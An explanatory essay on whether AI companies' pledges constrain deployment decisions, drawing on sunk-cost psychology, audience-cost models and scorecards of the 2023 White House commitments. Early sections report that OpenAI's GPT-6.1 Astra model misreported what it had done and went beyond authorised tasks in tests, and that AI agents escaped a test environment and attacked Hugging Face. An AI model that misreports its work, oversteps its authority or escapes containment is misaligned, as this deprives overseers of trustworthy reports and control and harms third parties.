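# Do Earlier Pledges to Governments, Partners and Customers Constrain Later AI Deployment Decisions?

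## Kinds of pledge and what it means for one to constrain a decision

AI companies make promises about their models to governments, business partners, customers and the public. A company may promise to supply a model by a certain date, to keep one off the market until it passes certain tests, or to let government scientists and outside auditors examine it. A pledge is a statement to another party about one's own future conduct, whether or not it is legally binding. It is an open question whether pledges change what companies later do with their frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time). The question matters most when a company learns something new between the promise and the release.

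OpenAI shelved the planned October launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after learning in September 2026 that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests the model misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform.

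The October date was a plan, and Rai does not report that OpenAI had promised the model to anyone. Suppose that it had, and that a government ministry had signed an agreement for the model and retrained its staff to use it. OpenAI would then have had an extra reason to launch despite the same test results. Suppose instead that OpenAI had promised the ministry never to release a model that exceeds its authority. The promise and the test results would both have been reasons to cancel the launch, and an observer could not easily have told which one led OpenAI to do so.

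### Four ways to sort pledges

A pledge can be a promise to deliver, which commits its maker to release, supply or continue something, often by a date, or a promise to hold back, which commits its maker not to release, train or permit something unless conditions are met. OpenAI has made both. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter, controlled by a nonprofit. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI promised that the corporation would supply the nonprofit with AI models, research access and staff free of charge, as far as the nonprofit reasonably needs them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy by which it decides when a model is safe to release, contains a promise to hold back. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 Update* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to stop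 developing a model further once it reaches "critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cyber operations or AI research. Not For Private Gain is an advocacy group that considers the reorganisation a loss for the public.

A promise to give testers early access can also commit a developer to delaying a release. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing frontier models with advanced cyber capabilities. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), participating developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other "trusted partners". This would delay the release only if the model were otherwise ready before the access period ended.

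Whether a pledge is made to a state, a partner company, a paying customer or the general public determines who can notice a breach and who has reason to complain. The Preparedness Framework and its counterpart at the AI company Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), are addressed to the public, so anyone can compare a company's conduct with its text. The RSP sets out the safeguards that Anthropic's models need as they grow more capable. A customer with a supply contract knows its own terms and little else. Pledges to a state may be public or not. The White House finalised its testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders had no text to check a developer's behaviour against.

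Pledges range in legal force from contracts to bare statements. OpenAI's corporation and nonprofit agreed to sign a contract giving a committee of the nonprofit's board an approval right over safety matters. The California memorandum is a signed agreement with a public authority and ends only if both sides consent. Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump in September 2026. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories left open that lawmakers might one day make its steps compulsory, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

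A statute can also give legal force to a company's own policy. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with European rules and with SB 53, a California law that exposes the company to penalties if it does not follow the framework. Not For Private Gain reads this framework as a weaker version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which would mean that the legal risk applies to the weaker policy. For instance, the Preparedness Framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the new framework largely covers models that it deploys externally.

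Qualification is the hardest of the four to judge from a headline. A qualified pledge carries conditions, soft verbs or a reserved right to revise it. In July 2023, seven companies gave the White House a set of voluntary commitments that covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier. A company behind the frontier could therefore have kept releasing models that its promise did not cover. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the condition to models more powerful than the company's own best. The commitments also had an exit clause, which says when a company may leave a pledge without breaking it. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

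A soft verb such as "aim to" makes a pledge less constraining. On 3 December 2026 the Accord's signatories met officials to set dates, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the result. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, and said they "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. A company that misses the first deadline has broken its pledge, but one that misses the second can say that it aimed to meet it. Vague wording can have much the same effect. One of the 2023 commitments was to empower trust and safety teams "generally", and it is hard to imagine conduct that would plainly break it.

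The main pledges on frontier models from 2023 to the end of 2026 vary along all four lines:

| Date | Pledge and parties | What the makers undertook | Force and qualification | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Commitments to the White House by seven companies; eight more joined in September 2023, Apple in July 2024 | Eight commitments on product safety, security and public trust | Voluntary; until regulation covers the same issues | Wang and colleagues |
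| 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments by AI companies at the Seoul summit | Safety measures for frontier AI | Voluntary | Wang and colleagues |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, to the public (version still in force in September 2026) | Rules on when a model is safe to release; a stop to development at critical capability | Company policy; OpenAI can revise it | Not For Private Gain |
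| October 2025 | OpenAI's memorandum with California | A nonprofit board committee keeps the power to halt releases | Signed agreement; ends only by mutual consent | California Attorney General |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Narrower safety rules, largely for external deployment | Company policy; penalties under SB 53 | Not For Private Gain |
| June 2026 | Pre-release access framework, for developers who opt in | Government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners | Voluntary; no mandatory licensing | White House |
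| September 2026 | White House Accord, six companies | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an external auditor, a board committee | Voluntary | Hindustan Times |
| December 2026 | Milestones for the Accord | Internal team and auditor by 31 December; minimum standards and a board review by 31 January 2027 | Voluntary; "will aim to" for the board review | CNA |

In the June order, the president instructs his agencies, and a developer makes a pledge only when it says it will take part. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* that OpenAI did so within days.

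### Who takes a deployment decision

A deployment decision is a choice to release, delay, restrict or withdraw an AI model, or to use it internally. One model usually goes through several such decisions. Staff use it first, then selected partners, then paying customers, and a pledge may cover one of these steps but not the others. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The choices that mattered were how to test an unreleased model, whether to supervise it and how soon to resume after a partial fix. A pledge that covered only public release would not have applied to any of them.

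Several layers of a company have a say in deployment decisions. At OpenAI, under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges which capability thresholds a model has crossed and whether the safeguards suffice. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board sits above the executives and can require changes, including halting a release, even where the company's risk thresholds would permit it. On safety questions, the directors of the for-profit corporation may consider only OpenAI's mission and must disregard stockholders' financial interests.

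OpenAI has also made a pledge about who fills these seats. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's. Under the agreement with California, at least one more director was to do the same within a year. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a similar condition requiring at least two such directors, including the committee's chair. According to Not For Private Gain, ten months after the reorganisation OpenAI had not named the second, and every other nonprofit director also sat on the corporation's board.

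The people who make a promise are therefore often not the people who later decide. Chief executives signed the Accord for most of the companies, and OpenAI's president signed for his. A release some months later depends on testers, safety staff, executives and perhaps a board committee. In October 2026, American security agencies advised developers to start or resume deployments only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Under that advice senior leaders make the final judgement, but they depend on what the people below them report. A pledge can change the outcome only if someone involved in the decision knows of it and gives it weight.

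### Constraint as a counterfactual

A pledge constrains a decision when the company acts differently from how it would have acted had it promised nothing. The comparison holds everything else fixed, including the evidence about the model. If e stands for that evidence, the effect of a pledge on a release is

Pr(release | pledge, e) − Pr(release | no pledge, e),

the probability that the company releases the model having made the pledge, minus the probability that it would have released the same model, with the same test results, having made none. A promise to deliver that constrains makes the difference positive, and a promise to hold back that constrains makes it negative. If the difference is zero, the pledge had no influence on whether the company released. (One can write the same comparison for the length of a delay.) The difficulty is that the company either made the pledge or did not,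 so for any single decision an observer sees only one side of the subtraction.

A company that promises what it was going to do anyway can keep its promise without being constrained by it. A promise can also constrain a company that eventually breaks it. For example, a developer might promise to wait for an audit, wait three months longer than it otherwise would have, and then release without the audit.

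Compliance scores therefore don't measure whether a pledge changed what a company did. Wang and colleagues broke the 2023 commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked 16 companies' public documents against them; the average company scored 53%. One indicator is whether the company advances AI safety research. A laboratory that already employed safety researchers before July 2023 earns that point without changing anything. The scores can also miss real changes, because a company that tightened its security in response to the commitments but published nothing about it earns no point for security. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether they acted differently because of it. The Accord raises the same difficulty, since one of its four layers is an internal team. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces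 AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that many AI developers already have internal safety teams.

Better evidence comes from minutes, messages or testimony showing that somebody raised the pledge and that the plan changed as a result. Kolter testified in Musk v. Altman, a trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that its requests for more data had caused further delays. His testimony is good evidence that the committee affects release dates, but weaker evidence that the memorandum with California does, because the committee's authority dates from September 2024, thirteen months before OpenAI signed the memorandum. Not For Private Gain found no details of when or why the committee used its powers. The memorandum cannot have caused delays before October 2025.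 For later delays, the question is whether OpenAI would have weakened the committee if it had promised California nothing.

When a company keeps a promise at a visible loss, that is stronger evidence that the promise constrained it than when it keeps one at no loss, since companies seldom accept losses they could easily avoid. But the loss alone doesn't show why the company accepted it. OpenAI gave up an October launch when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for reporting back to the user. A model that misreports its own actions is also a poor product, so OpenAI had reasons to withhold it whatever it had promised about safety.

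Comparing signatories with companies that made no promise comes closest to showing what the signatories would have done without the pledge. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Lisa Su of the chip company AMD attended the White House meeting in September 2026 but did not sign the Accord, and neither did the executives of the software company Palantir. If Microsoft also hires an external auditor and sets up a board committee by early 2027, the Accord probably added little; if only the signatories do, it may have added something. The comparison is rough because companies chose whether to sign, and those that already planned audits had the least to lose by signing. State laws also complicate it. Crowell & Moring mention safety audits in Illinois and new Californian laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors, so a signatory that hires an auditor in December may be responding to state law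 rather than the Accord.

The staggered signing of the 2023 commitments is a flawed test for a similar reason. Wang and colleagues found that companies that signed earlier tended to score higher, as did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Those companies also had the most developed safety work to report, so the same pattern would appear even if the commitments had changed nothing.

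Promises to deliver are harder to assess than promises to hold back, because a company normally wants to release what it has built. When a company launches on the promised day, an observer can't tell whether the promise or the prospect of sales led it to do so. The informative cases are those in which bad test results arrived between the promise and the promised date, and to judge them an observer needs to know what the company knew when it decided whether to launch.

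## The view that pledges push their makers to go on

People who think that pledges push their makers to go on expect that a promise to deliver will sometimes lead a company to launch despite bad test results. Their arguments come from two fields. Psychologists who study investment decisions argue that people who have put money or their own judgement into a plan find it hard to admit that the plan was a mistake. Political scientists who study international crises argue that leaders who commit themselves in public create a penalty for backing down, often on purpose. The psychologists treat persistence as an error, while the political scientists think it can be the correct choice given the penalty.

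### Sunk cost

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that has been spent and can't be recovered. A basic principle of economics, which Heath (1995) calls marginal decision making, is that a person should weigh only future costs and benefits, because past ones are the same whatever happens next. People often weigh past costs anyway. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, give the example of a man who wins a free ticket to a football game and persuades a friend to buy one for $12 and go with him. A blizzard starts before the game. The winner decides the game isn't worth the snow, but his friend wants to go to avoid wasting the $12. Both men face the same storm and the same game, and the $12 is gone whether or not the friend goes.

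Arkes and Blumer tested this with real money at the Ohio University Theater. After each of the first 60 buyers asked for a 1982–83 season ticket, the seller charged the normal $15, or $13, or $8, in an order randomised beforehand, and explained the lower prices as a promotion. The researchers excluded six people who were buying as couples, since couples would decide together whether to attend. They collected the colour-coded stubs after each of the ten plays.

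| Price paid | People | Average tickets used, first five plays | Average tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

All the buyers had chosen to buy before they learned the price and were then randomly assigned one, so there was no reason to expect the full-price group to like theatre more than the others. Its members still used about 0.8 more tickets on average over the first five plays than either discount group. Over the last five plays, the differences were not statistically significant.

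The groups were small, and the first-half differences reached the usual 5% significance threshold only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in the predicted direction alone. Oddly, people who saved $7 also behaved almost exactly like people who saved $2. If every dollar spent added to the pressure to attend, the $8 group should have attended least.

Arkes and Blumer also gave students a written problem closer to a product launch. The students imagined being president of an airline company that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to conventional radar. With the project 90% complete, a rival began selling a radar-invisible plane that was faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the money to finish. Other students read a version in which the company had spent nothing and an employee proposed using the last $1 million of research funds on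 such a plane. Only 10 of 60 agreed.

In a follow-up, students estimated the plane's chance of financial success. Those who had already invested put it at 41% on average, and those who had not put it at 34%. This matters for deployment decisions, because it suggests that past spending can affect how people read the evidence as well as how much weight they give it. A team that has spent two years on a promised model might look at the same test results as an outside assessor and come away less worried. (Arkes and Blumer measured beliefs about profit, and it is a further step to assume that beliefs about accidents shift in the same way.)

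Finishing may have been the sensible choice in the plane problem. As Northcraft (1986) explains, a small final expense can bring a large return on a project with heavy up-front costs, even if the project never recovers its total cost. The students who had already invested could get a $10 million plane for one more million, while those who had not could get only what $1 million would buy. Arkes and Blumer did run a version in which the new plane would cost $10 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes, but those students had to pay the full price. No group could get a $10 million plane for $1 million without having spent anything before. Some of the 41 may therefore have considered only future costs and returns and thought the last million was a bargain. The rival's better plane makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

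The same objection applies to AI. Releasing a trained model costs little compared with training it. A developer that goes ahead after a disappointing test may be doing so because the remaining cost is small, and it would then make the same decision if someone else had paid for the training.

Arkes and Blumer's ski-trip problem avoids this difficulty. Students imagined having bought a $100 ticket for a weekend in Michigan and a $50 ticket for a weekend in Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more. They then learned that the trips were on the same dates and neither ticket could be returned. They had no forward-looking reason to choose Michigan, yet 33 of 61 did. When Arkes and Blumer repeated the question with three more groups to see whether economics courses helped, about a third of each group chose Michigan, and the courses made no significant difference. The share of people who follow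 a sunk cost seems to vary a good deal between samples, even on an identical question.

### Why people follow sunk costs

Arkes and Blumer's own explanation is that people do not want to appear wasteful. They asked students to imagine having two identical frozen dinners, one bought on sale for $3 and the other for $5, and being able to eat only one. Most had no preference. Of the rest, 21 chose the $5 dinner and 2 chose the $3 dinner. Throwing away the more expensive meal felt like a bigger waste, although the money had already been spent in both cases.

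The economist Richard Thaler explained the friend in the snowstorm with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. In this theory, each additional loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose that losing x dollars causes √x units of pain, that the storm is as unpleasant as losing $16, and that the game gives 4 units of pleasure. The man with the free ticket is indifferent, because going gives him 4 − √16 = 0, the same as staying at home. His friend paid $9 for his ticket. If the friend goes, he gets 4 − √(16 + 9) = −1. If he stays at home, he gets −√9 = −3. He goes because the storm adds less pain when he already feels a loss.

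The result depends on the friend still counting the $9 as a loss when he decides. If he wrote it off, he would be indifferent too. Prospect theory also holds that people give extra weight to losses that are certain. Cancelling a project makes the loss of everything spent on it certain, while continuing leaves some chance of getting it back.

### Self-justification

A related explanation is self-justification, which, unlike the desire to avoid waste, depends on who made the original decision. When a person's chosen plan goes badly, stopping would mean admitting that the choice was wrong, while putting in more money postpones the admission and might still prove the choice right. If the extra money is lost as well, the person has more to justify. *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (Staw, 1981) describes how people who try to recover from a setback by committing more resources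 can enter a cycle of this kind. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what was already put in or said.

Barry Staw, an organisational psychologist, tested the idea on 240 business school students in an experiment reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). The students played managers deciding how to invest a company's money. Staw varied whether they had made an earlier investment decision themselves or had taken over after somebody else made it, and whether they learned that the earlier investment had done well or badly. All the students then decided how much more to put into the same option.

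Students who were responsible for a failed choice put more into it than students whose earlier choice had succeeded put into theirs. A manager who simply learned from results would have put less into the failed option. The students responsible for the failure also put in more than students who faced the same failure but had not made the original choice. Because the company's past loss was the same for these last two groups, a general dislike of waste can't explain the gap between them, but personal responsibility can.

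This evidence is limited because the students were playing a role, with no money or career at stake. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, also lists one later attempt with mixed results and one that failed. Arkes and Blumer's own evidence on personal involvement was uneven. When they rewrote the plane problem to be about "Acme Airline" instead of the student's own company, 37 of 58 students said they would finish the plane, compared with 41 of 48 in the original version. But when they changed the ski problem so that the student had won a free trip to either Michigan or Wisconsin instead of paying, the answers did not change significantly.

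### How a promise starts the process

These experiments concern money already spent, which a promise alone does not involve. The "low-ball" sales technique is a closer parallel to a pledge. A car dealer gets a customer to agree to buy at a discount and then removes the discount. Customers who have agreed are more willing to buy at the higher price than they would have been otherwise. Arkes and Blumer distinguish this effect from sunk cost because the customer has made only a verbal commitment and has no money at stake.

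A promise to deliver can still create sunk costs by prompting people to spend. A developer that promises a model to a ministry by October may rent computing capacity, hire support staff and turn down other customers. By September it has spent money it would not otherwise have spent. The promise also associates the plan with whoever signed it.

If self-justification explains why people persist, it should matter who decides. The people who make a company's promises are often not those who later judge whether a model is ready. If the executive who signed the agreement also has the final say on the launch, Staw's result suggests that bad news will influence the decision less than it should. A board committee that had no part in the promise is like the students in Staw's study who took over someone else's investment, so it should find it easier to stop the launch.

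### From personal to institutional reasons

Jerry Ross and Barry Staw extended this account from individuals to organisations. They studied Expo 86, a world's fair in Vancouver that the government of British Columbia went on with while the expected deficit grew. They argued that the reasons for continuing a project change as it gets older. At first they are economic, because the organisation expects the project to pay. When the results disappoint, personal reasons take over, because the people responsible want to show that they were right. Social reasons follow once outsiders are watching and stopping would mean losing face. Eventually, budgets, jobs and political supporters make the project so much a part of the institution that it would carry on even if nobody still believed in the original case.

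When a developer promises a model to a ministry, the economic stage is the signing, when both sides expect to gain. After a bad test, the executive who negotiated the agreement has a personal reason to defend it, and once the minister has announced it, there is a social reason too. By the time the ministry has retired its old software and the developer has built a department around the account, cancelling would disrupt both organisations. A test result can directly refute the economic case, but it has little bearing on the personal, social and organisational reasons to continue. The stages are based on case studies, in which researchers cannot observe the same project without the earlier commitments, so the order is better read as a common pattern than as a law.

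The senators who defended the Tennessee–Tombigbee Waterway in 1981 are an example of social reasons in public debate. Arkes and Blumer quote Senator Denton as saying that ending a project after spending $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". The senators may have had other motives for wanting the waterway, but they evidently expected the argument to persuade the public, so they thought voters would blame them for the waste if they stopped.

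Others have planned to exploit this. Arkes and Blumer also quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get more plants under construction before opponents noticed. By the time they challenged a licence, he said, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground" and nobody would stop the industry. He wanted to spend money early to limit what governments could decide later. He was relying on others not wanting to abandon a half-built plant, and did not have to make any mistake himself.

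### Audience costs

Political scientists have studied deliberate commitment in more detail, mostly in the context of war. In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling proposed that states could make their commitments more credible by tying their own hands (Reiter 2025, *Introduction*). An opponent has more reason to believe a state's threat to fight if the state has made it impossible or very damaging for itself to back down.

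One deterrent to backing down from a public statement is the audience cost, the penalty a leader or firm suffers with voters, allies, customers or staff for doing so. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) uses this idea to model a public dispute between two states, in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost that rises the longer the confrontation has gone on. A leader who cares little about the issue therefore does best to give in early, so one who stays in shows the opponent something about how much the issue matters to him. If the confrontation lasts long enough, backing down becomes worse for him than fighting, and he will fight even though he would have preferred a settlement at the start.

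Unexpectedly, the model implies that once the crisis has begun, publicly observable differences in military strength, or in how much each side has at stake, have no direct effect on which side backs down. The relative size of the audience costs matters instead. The side with the stronger domestic audience, for example a democracy, is always less likely to back down.

If the same logic holds for companies, a pledge constrains its maker more when more people would notice a breach and could act on it. A company would feel more pressure to meet a release date it had announced to millions of paying customers than one it had given in a confidential email. The White House's unpublished testing framework creates little audience cost with the public, but it can still create one with the officials who run the tests.

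An audience cost exists only if the audience has some reason to punish. *International Crises and Domestic Politics* models an election in which voters judge their leader's ability by how crises turn out. In this model, a declaration of foreign policy is credible only if the leader suffers at home for failing to carry it out. Otherwise it is cheap talk, a statement that can be made or broken without penalty. Customers may judge a company in a similar way. If it promises a model for October and doesn't deliver one, they may take that as evidence of how well it manages projects they can't observe.

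### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a leader to show that he means what he says. He can tie his hands by creating audience costs, which he will suffer only if he backs down. Or he can sink costs by doing something expensive now, such as mobilising troops, which he pays for whether or not he goes to war. Mobilising shows that he cares, because a leader who did not care would have kept the money. In its pure form, a sunk cost does not make backing down any worse for him afterwards, so it gives him no new reason to fight.

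Tying hands and sinking costs both have equivalents in business. A developer ties its hands when it announces a delivery date and agrees to pay compensation for missing it. It sinks a cost when it builds a data centre for a customer who has not yet signed. The two can persuade the customer equally well, but only the compensation agreement changes what the developer will want to do if a test goes badly.

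Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war at the outset than sinking costs does. Both the benefit and the risk arise because a public promise is painful to break. That makes a threat more convincing, so the opponent gives way more often, but it also makes retreat unattractive for the leader when the opponent does not give way.

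In the model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, so they never create an audience cost and then fail to respond to a challenge. Fearon noted that this is a puzzle, because the logic that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to hold in all real cases. The same puzzle arises for companies. If every public pledge carried a penalty large enough to make it binding, companies would make only the pledges they meant to keep and would very rarely break them.

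There is some evidence that the penalties can be large. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager, 2011) estimated how much approval a president would lose by backing down after a threat, compared with each of his other options, including fighting. Earlier work had mostly compared backing down with staying out of the crisis. Trager's comparison is more useful for a leader who has already made a threat, because he can no longer stay out. The estimates implied that in some circumstances presidents are sure to prefer fighting a war they will not win. Leaders also appear to understand such signals. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon) reported a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament, in which both tying hands and sinking costs affected how the politicians judged another state's resolve.

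All of this concerns war and elections. Customers can punish a company by buying from someone else, which is easier than removing a president. But they may also forgive a delay more readily than voters forgive a retreat, particularly if the company says the delay is for safety.

### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the effect of such penalties. A company can release a model on time, which is worth 100 to it, or withhold it, which is worth 0. Releasing it carries a probability p of an accident that would cost the company 1,000, so the expected value of releasing is 100 − 1,000p. This is positive when p is below 10%, so a company that has made no promises releases the model below that risk and withholds it above it.

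Now suppose that the company has promised to deliver the model and that breaking the promise would cost 150 in compensation and lost customers. Withholding the model is now worth −150, so the company releases when 100 − 1,000p is greater than −150, which means when p is below 25%.

Suppose instead that the company has promised the public not to release the model before an outside auditor approves it. The auditor has not approved it, and breaking the promise would cost the company 60. Releasing is now worth 100 − 60 − 1,000p, so the company releases only when p is below 4%.

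| What the company has promised | Value of releasing | Value of withholding | Releases when p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 − 1,000p | 0 | 10% |
| To deliver (costs 150 to break) | 100 − 1,000p | −150 | 25% |
| To hold back (costs 60 to break) | 40 − 1,000p | 0 | 4% |
| Both | 40 − 1,000p | −150 | 19% |

In general, if V is the value of releasing on time, A the cost of an accident, D the cost of breaking a promise to deliver and H the cost of breaking a promise to hold back, the company releases when

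p < (V + D − H) / A.

A company that has made both promises must break one of them, and its threshold shifts in favour of keeping the one that would hurt it more to break. In the example, that is the promise to deliver, so the company accepts almost twice the risk it would have accepted had it made neither promise.

By the counterfactual test from the previous section, the promise to deliver changes the decision only when the risk is between 10% and 25%. At 5% the company would release the model even without the promise, and at 30% it would withhold the model and pay the 150. At 20%, releasing is worth −100 and withholding is worth −150, so the company releases the model even though it expects to lose money and would have withheld the model without the promise.

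The example assumes that the company bears the whole cost of an accident. If other people bear half of it, the company counts only 500. Its threshold then rises from 10% to 20% without the promise to deliver, and from 25% to 50% with it.

A company might agree to this because it makes the promise before it knows what the tests will find. Suppose there is a four in five chance that the tests will put the risk at 2%, and a one in five chance that they will put it at 20%. Without a promise, the company releases in the good case, which is worth 80, and withholds in the bad case, which is worth 0, for an average of 64. With the promise, it releases in both cases, and the average falls to 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × (−100) = 44. The promise costs the company 20 on average, so it is worth making if the customer will pay more than 20 extra for a guaranteed delivery date.

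The customer will pay extra only if the company would face a heavy penalty for breaking the promise. If the penalty were 50, the company would withhold the model in the bad case, since losing 50 is better than losing 100. A customer who understood this would still expect to get no model one time in five. This is Fearon's point about tying hands, applied to a sale. The penalty makes the promise worth paying for, and it also leads the company to release a model with a 20% chance of a serious accident.

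### Where sunk costs enter the calculation

Suppose the company also spent 400 on training the model. It has spent this whether or not it releases, so releasing is worth 100 − 1,000p − 400 and withholding is worth −400. The 400 cancels, and the threshold is still 10%. The same is true for any other amount and in every row of the table. Anything the company has already received for making the promise also cancels, unless the company must pay it back when it breaks the promise. In that case the refund is part of the cost of breaking it.

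A sunk cost can therefore affect the decision only by making one option worse than the other from now on. It can do this psychologically, if the people deciding feel that cancelling would waste the 400. If that feels as bad to them as losing another 50, withholding is worth −450 to them and the threshold rises to 15%. It can also do this through reputation, because investors or voters may treat an abandoned project as proof of bad judgement. Whoever cancels it then suffers a penalty that whoever releases it avoids, at least for a while. Senator Denton's argument relied on a penalty of this kind. It affects the decision in the same way as the penalty for breaking a promise to deliver, and a manager who responds to it may be reasoning correctly about his own career while making a bad decision for the company.

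An outsider who sees only the release cannot tell these causes apart, but they call for different remedies. Handing the decision to someone who did not make the promise should weaken self-justification but not the audience cost, because customers will be just as annoyed with the company whoever decides. A clause that allows delay after a failed safety test should lower the audience cost, since the company loses less by waiting. It should do little about self-justification, because the executive who signed the agreement still has to admit that the plan went wrong.

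## The views that pledges give way or bind only when enforced

In the worked example, it cost the company 150 to break a promise to deliver and 60 to break a promise to hold back. If both costs were zero, the company would release its model at the same level of risk as a company that had promised nothing. People who regard voluntary AI pledges as cheap talk believe that the real costs are close to zero, so a company keeps a pledge only until keeping it becomes expensive. Others believe that the costs vary widely with a pledge's wording, who receives it and what the company loses by leaving it. On their view, a company might drop a public statement of principle with little thought and still honour a contract it would much rather escape.

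### Why pledges might give way

Competition can make a promise harder to keep. A company might promise to hold back while it has no close rival, then find a year later that withholding a model means losing customers. If this loss is 50 in the example, a company that has promised nothing now releases at any risk below 15%, and one that has promised to hold back releases below 9%. The promise still lowers the threshold by six percentage points, as it did before the rival appeared. But the threshold of the company that promised has risen from 4% to 9%, and an outsider comparing the two dates would probably conclude that the promise had given way.

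Some companies' pledges depend on what their competitors do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that several measure risk relative to competitors. If each company may take as much risk as its rivals have, one careless release loosens the standard for all of them. In its February 2025 framework, Google warned that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

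Loose wording lets a company keep a promise without doing much. The 2023 commitments to the White House included bug bounties, rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Transformer's 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that the schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment but excluded jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as serious as pausing development. In its February 2025 policy, Meta promised to protect dangerous models from theft as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable", so cost alone could excuse a failure.

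Vague wording would matter less if someone independent interpreted it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI laboratories define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standards and interpret the results. Internal checks are also weak. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks a score of zero for internal audit, and most of the frameworks did not provide for an executive in charge of risk.

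*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* goes further and argues that no institution can compel a frontier laboratory to delay or withdraw a model. That claim was too strong even in 2026. In June, two months after the paper appeared, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies. But the department acted under export controls, so the episode is evidence that a state can use its legal powers to suspend a model, not that Anthropic's pledges had any force.

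Companies often keep the right to revise their pledges. In May 2024, sixteen AI companies met in Seoul and pledged to publish safety frameworks before a summit in France the following February. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) allows their approaches to "evolve" as long as the companies explain the changes publicly.

A right to revise a promise limits how much a company can lose by abandoning it. Suppose the company would lose 60 by openly breaking the promise, but only 5, through bad publicity, by announcing a new policy. It will announce the new policy and then comply with it. Its threshold then falls from 10% to 9.5%, instead of to 4% under the original promise. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker over time, and that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had learned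 something or relaxed its standards. The Seoul commitments allow a company to weaken its framework only if it explains why.

### What the scorecards found

The most detailed evidence on whether companies kept their pledges to a government is the study by Wang and colleagues of the 2023 White House commitments. Each of the study's 30 indicators is a phrase from the commitments, and a company earned the point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the phrase required. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363, about three-quarters. The whole team then settled the rest.

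The average of 53% appears as 52% in the abstract that Wang and colleagues published in the conference proceedings. OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%, and Apple came last with 13%. The averages for the separate commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score | What earned or lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | 14 companies got full marks, and eight of them make no audio or image models |
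| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 companies report what their models can do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only two companies showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 joined a government consortium, but only two showed that they share non-public information with the government |
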